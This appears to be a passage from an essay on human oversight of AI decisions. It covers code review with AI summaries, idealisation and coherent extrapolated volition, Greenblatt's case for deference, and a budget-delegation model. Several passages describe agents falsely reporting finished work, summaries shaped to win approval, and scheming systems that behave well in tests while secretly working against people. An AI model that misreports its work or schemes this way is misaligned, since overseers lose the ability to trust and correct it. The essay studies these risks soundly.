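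Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. At least part of the difference arises because RADAR picks out the safest changes, which would have caused less trouble than the rest even if its review had caught nothing.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In the example of 400 changes, reviewers would have to read 40, which would take 20 hours at half an hour each. Even if the company found the extra reviewers, nobody would read the other 360 changes, which would include 40% of those that cause incidents.

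Reviewers who see only the unusual changes also lose some understanding of the program, and Adams and colleagues count shared understanding as one of the purposes of code review. These reviewers may lose track of what the routine changes have done, which they need to know to judge the unusual ones.

### Letting AI summarise

With short summaries, a reviewer could cover every change but would have almost no time to think about each one. Someone reading at Brysbaert's average speed gets through about 214 words in 54 seconds. AI can also help by finding faults. At Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer, though a person still has to approve each change.

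People may check the summary instead of the code. A similar problem may have arisen in the Cisco study, where some developers added explanatory notes for their reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. Either the developers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had relied on the notes instead of thinking for themselves. The researchers read 300 of the reviews and favoured the first explanation, since reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code. But someone with 54 seconds doesn't have the time those reviewers had to look beyond the notes.

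An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make this worse. If a company trains its agents using approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward summaries that are confident and easy to skim.

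The reviewer could spend the six hours comparing 12 randomly chosen summaries with the code. This would give an idea of how often the summaries are misleading, but it wouldn't show which of the other 388 to distrust.

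## Two proposals for acting without informing the person

A reviewer with 400 code changes to approve each day will know little about most of them, however good the summaries are. Idealisation and deference are two proposals for making good decisions despite this ignorance. In idealisation, an AI works out what the principal (here, the reviewer) would choose if better informed, and acts on that. In deference, the principal lets the AI decide.

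### What a fully informed person would want

Idealisation comes from a philosophical debate about what makes something good for a person. People often want things by mistake, which is a problem for the simple answer that it's good for them to get what they want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused.

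*Full-information accounts* define a person's good as what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to those facts. By this test, a craving is not rational if it would fade once the person had fully taken in its consequences.

Peter Railton (1986) added another step, which is to ask what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want, because the two may need different things. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person should look up when it starts, but their informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer whose informed self has learned to love difficult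 mathematics, a taste that has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

The formula for the value of information shows why this idea is attractive. A principal who learns *i* picks the option *a* with the highest E(u | a, i). An AI that already knows both *i* and the principal's aims *u* can pick the same option without teaching the principal anything. If it knows that option B will yield 100, it takes B, and the principal gets 100, just as they would have after a year of studying B.

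### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed something similar as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

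In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement here doesn't mean a majority vote.

Extrapolation seems to avoid the limits of attention and time, because only the extrapolated person has to study. Someone who would need ten years of training to follow a decision could go on with their life while the AI predicted what they would think after the training. The expertise gap is harder to overcome, because education can change what a person wants. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred comes from a place where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred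 would need years of teaching to answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become.

Yudkowsky calls this the *distance* of an extrapolation. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion if someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks people who help their friends should stick to short-distance predictions of what those friends would want, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering. An AI could go further, but it should need much stronger grounds for doing something that people can't understand than for preventing something. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to us, he thinks that might be a good reason to stop people destroying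 cheesecakes, but not to make everyone eat them. If people's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down.

### One informed self or many

The formula uses the same *u* throughout, so it assumes that the principal's aims don't change as they learn. That's reasonable for Fred's diamond, but less so for a choice between very different lives. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers people choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever they choose, they will come to value different things.

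In a review, Norlin (1995) explains why Connie Rosati thinks this makes a fully informed adviser impossible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of deliberate insensitivity. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

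David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarise his argument, some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one can bias the experience of the next. To avoid this bias, the informed self might forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life is different from living it, and the process might drive the informed self mad. Its views would also change over time, leaving several informed selves with conflicting advice. It might even conclude that the actual person's life was too limited to be worth living, as people might think of their own lives after a severe brain injury. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader point that the limits idealisation removes are part of what makes us value things as we do.

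Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options. An account based on everything the person is capable of knowing might avoid those arguments.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 defend Yudkowsky's proposal differently, arguing that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of a person's good, while a definition of that good has to give the right answer in every case. They suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of the person, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade with one another. This deals with the conflicting voices and avoids the need for amnesia. But no member would have lived every life, the result would depend on which versions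 were included, and the members might still look down on the actual person.

The parliament is good enough for many ordinary decisions. A patient considering Abilify needs to know only how much the restlessness would bother them and how much responding to the drug would help, without comparing all possible lives. Even here the parliament may have two voices, because the patient may weigh the same side effect differently while depressed than after recovering. The objections are much more serious for a question such as what humanity should become, because the possible answers would produce people with very different values.

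### Advice that the actual person can't check

Rosati also argues that something can be good for people only if it connects with what they care about. Norlin gives the example of a tactless person whose informed self has enough empathy to feel how the tactlessness hurts friends. The actual person may lack that empathy and be unmoved by the informed self's advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals about who they want to be are part of what motivates them. This reply works only for a tactless person who would like to be kinder.

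Shemmer is stricter and says the informed self should give only advice it could justify to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Suppose someone is about to drink petrol, thinking it's gin. Their informed self can justify a warning, because the person wants to stay alive and can have the liquid tested. Now suppose someone wants to see an action film but would hate it and enjoy a drama. The informed self knows this only from having watched both. Nothing the actual person could learn beforehand, even in principle, would justify changing their mind. So, on Shemmer's reading of Railton, the informed self can't recommend the drama, although most of us think it would have been better for them.

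If Shemmer is right, the advice that binds people is mostly about how to achieve what they already want. The AI could often give such advice in a sentence ("that's petrol"), without simulating an idealised version of the person. Idealisation is more useful when the facts are too technical for the principal, but then someone the principal trusts has to be able to follow the justification.

The person also has to believe that the advice comes from their informed self. An AI that had extrapolated badly, or was lying, could send the same message. Yudkowsky concedes that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it extrapolation, since a program could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the movements of its leaves. With the Riemann hypothesis, sceptics could read the few lines stating the theorem and leave the proof to a proof checker, but nobody has written a comparable statement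 of what Fred would want.

There may not even be an independent fact about what is good for the person to check the AI's answer against. David Enoch points out that we put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If a person's desires are what make things good for them, he asks, why would the desires need improving? Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealisation against this objection, despite his earlier criticism of full-information accounts. He compares it to cleansing the palate before tasting ice cream, which gives the taster a more accurate idea of each flavour, although there is still no right answer beyond which one they prefer. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. If Sobel is right, people can only check the AI's answer by examining how the AI arrived at it.

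Researchers could still test short extrapolations. Before a deliberative poll, an AI could predict how participants' opinions would change, and the organisers could compare its predictions with the results. In Dallas it would have had to predict the sharp fall in support for baby bonds. A good record would be a reason to trust its predictions about what people would think after a weekend of study, but researchers can't run the same test for people who think a thousand times faster.

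In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation can give anyone an authoritative standard of value. People can consult hypothetical versions of themselves, but they have to choose how much authority to give each one. He compares the favourite world of a vastly enlarged version of himself, which he might not understand at all, with a world of happy puppies, and calls the puppies a fairly safe bet.

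### Ants on a spaceship

An AI far more capable than people might have options for which we have no concepts. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. In one, people do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when the colonies start to die. In another, people understand the disease but are allowed only to give the ants information, and no ant can understand an explanation of infection.

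The last memoir is about idealisation, with a council trying to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that people do. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be so unlike a real ant. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

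The comparison may exaggerate the problem. People have language and mathematics, and can build on what earlier generations learned. Conitzer considers whether people could still contribute usefully to decisions with enough effort and help, but sees no reason to be confident that they could. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. With the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the main obstacle was length, not missing concepts. But people had posed that question in terms they had defined, whereas Conitzer worries about options nobody has thought of.

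### Greenblatt's case for deference

In his February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt ranks Yudkowsky's goal well below deference. He expects that an AI directly pursuing humanity's extrapolated volition would bring extra difficulties and risks. He prefers AI systems that keep humanity's options open and remain *corrigible*, meaning they follow the instructions of some group of people, are honest with them, and don't interfere with their ability to change the system.

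At its fullest, deference in his sense means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing major risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks it will become hard to avoid, mainly because people are slow. AI systems no smarter than the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast. At that speed, an AI that waited one day for a person's decision would lose a month of its own working time and fall behind a rival that didn't wait. He also expects that people will eventually be unable to contain an AI that is working against them, and would then depend on its good intentions whether or not they had chosen to.

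The argument about speed is strongest when rivals refuse to wait. If they all agreed to slow down, each could afford more human decisions.

Greenblatt's first condition for safe deference is that the systems aren't *scheming*, meaning secretly working against people while appearing cooperative. They must also do good work on tasks people can't check, such as assessing whether the next generation of AI will be safe. This requires sound judgment in areas where mistakes take a long time to show. To limit the risk of scheming, he would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

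Developers would look for these qualities by testing how the systems behave. But a scheming system would behave well in tests, and outsiders could tamper with the training data. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to rule out such problems first, and for most of the essay he assumes that they have. Commercial pressure won't rule them out, because a scheming system that is waiting to act looks at least as good to customers as an honest one. He says he is very uncertain about how to estimate the chance that deference would go well.

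Greenblatt hopes that if the first systems are good enough, even if imperfect, they will make their successors safer and wiser, and that those will do the same in turn. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but less confident that developers will reach the starting point. Given a good start, he puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over less careful rivals. This is his personal estimate rather than an experimental result.

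### Buying time and keeping control

Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks, and he would much prefer to have more time. He thinks deferring is probably the best option only if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time. If decades were available, he would consider slowing or pausing AI and looking for other ways to reduce the risk, including enhancing human abilities.

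He also rejects speed as a reason to wait for a more capable system. Suppose people need four months to prepare for deference, and the work they hand over would take them 20 months. An AI 20 times as fast finishes that work in a month, for a total of five months. One 500 times as fast finishes in just over a day, but the total is still about four months. The more capable system saves less than a month and may be harder to make safe.

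AI systems could help gain time by negotiating with rivals or sharing safety methods. But a company might ignore their advice to slow down, or tell them to go as fast as possible, which Greenblatt says would destroy some of the value of deferring. Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA similarly deferred to advice it had helped to shape.

Greenblatt would keep long-term decisions about values in human hands, including how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. People could also make the strategic choices for a while if the AI systems were good at everything else, but he expects human work to become too slow for that. Values can't be fully separated from the work left to the systems, just as citizens can't fully separate aims from means when they leave the means to experts. For example, the systems would have to work out what counts as manipulating people when the manipulator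 is far cleverer than they are, which partly depends on people's values. Greenblatt hopes this will be much easier than predicting everything people would want on reflection, but it means his version of deference includes some idealisation.

### Listening or delegating

Economists have a simple model of when to let an expert decide. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the case where the decision-maker listens to a biased expert but keeps the decision. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compared this with delegating the decision to the expert.

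Suppose a director has to set a budget, and the right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. Only the expert knows θ. The director's loss is the square of the difference, in millions, between the budget and θ. The expert wants a budget of θ + *b*, where *b* is the expert's bias.

A director who decides without any information should choose the middle, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the expert decides, the budget is always *b* too high, so the loss is *b*².

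Listening works less well than one might expect, because the director can believe the expert only when the expert speaks vaguely. If the director believed exact figures, the expert would add *b* to every one. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the expert says either "low" or "high". The expert says "low" when θ is below 0.3, and the director sets the budget at the middle of that range, 0.15. After "high", the director chooses 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets. Below that point the expert prefers the lower budget and above it the higher one, so the expert never gains by lying.

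In general, the dividing point is 1/2 − 2*b*, and the director's average loss is:

loss with two messages = 1/48 + b²

With two messages, the loss is always 1/48 more than the loss from delegating, which is *b*². When the bias *b* is small, the expert can credibly use more than two messages, but delegating is still better. The loss with *N* messages is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which exceeds *b*² whenever *N* is at least 2.

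| Bias (*b*) | Loss from delegating | Lowest loss from listening | Loss from deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert can't say anything useful, because even an expert who knew that θ was 0 would have no reason to admit it. Delegating still beats deciding uninformed until the bias reaches about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12. Beyond that, the director does better to ignore the expert, unless the director can limit the expert's choice. With a bias of 0.3, capping the budget at 0.7 reduces the loss from delegating from 0.090 to 0.054.

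The director in this model knows the size of the bias, but people may not know how biased an AI is. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of sharing the director's aims exactly and a 10% chance of having a bias of 1. The average loss from delegating is then 0.1, which is greater than the loss from deciding uninformed. This is why Greenblatt gives so much weight to scheming, which an AI might hide until it was in charge.

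In this model, the director can understand anything the expert says, but has good reason not to believe an exact figure because their interests conflict. If the expert had no bias, the director could ask for θ, and delegating would have no advantage.

A limit on comprehension gives a different reason to delegate. Suppose the expert is honest, but the director can take in only "low" or "high". Listening leads to a loss of 1/48, while delegating leads to none. If the director could take in ten grades, the loss from listening would fall to 1/1,200. A modest improvement in what the director can absorb would therefore remove most of the advantage of delegating to an honest expert, but it would not make a biased expert more believable.

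### What each proposal leaves for the person to judge

With idealisation, Fred doesn't have to know anything about the boxes. But someone has to decide how to construct the informed Fred, including whether to give him only more facts or a better character too, and which versions of him get a vote. A non-expert can have views on these choices, since they're about values, but may find it hard to foresee where they would lead. Fred then has to trust that the AI followed the procedure.

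A principal who defers to an AI has to judge the expert instead of the procedure. They need to judge, at least roughly, how competent the AI is and how far its aims differ from their own. A track record helps if the principal can recognise a good result. People who keep some decisions for themselves also need enough information to make them. If they reserve the question of how to govern the Earth but no longer follow what the AI systems are doing, they will need a summary of the options and will have to trust whoever writes it.

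A principal could accept warnings without explanation but insist on reasons before agreeing to an action, much as Yudkowsky proposes for his AI. This works when waiting does little harm. NASA would have lost little by following an unexplained recommendation not to launch on a cold morning. But a patient who turns down a treatment because of an unexplained warning may be badly harmed by going without it.

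The two proposals also differ in how easily people can discover a mistake. A director who delegates budgets can check how the projects turned out and stop delegating. Fred can open box B to see whether the diamond is there. But if an AI acts on what Fred would want after a century of reflection, and he hates the result, he can't tell whether the AI made a mistake or whether he would like the result if he knew more.
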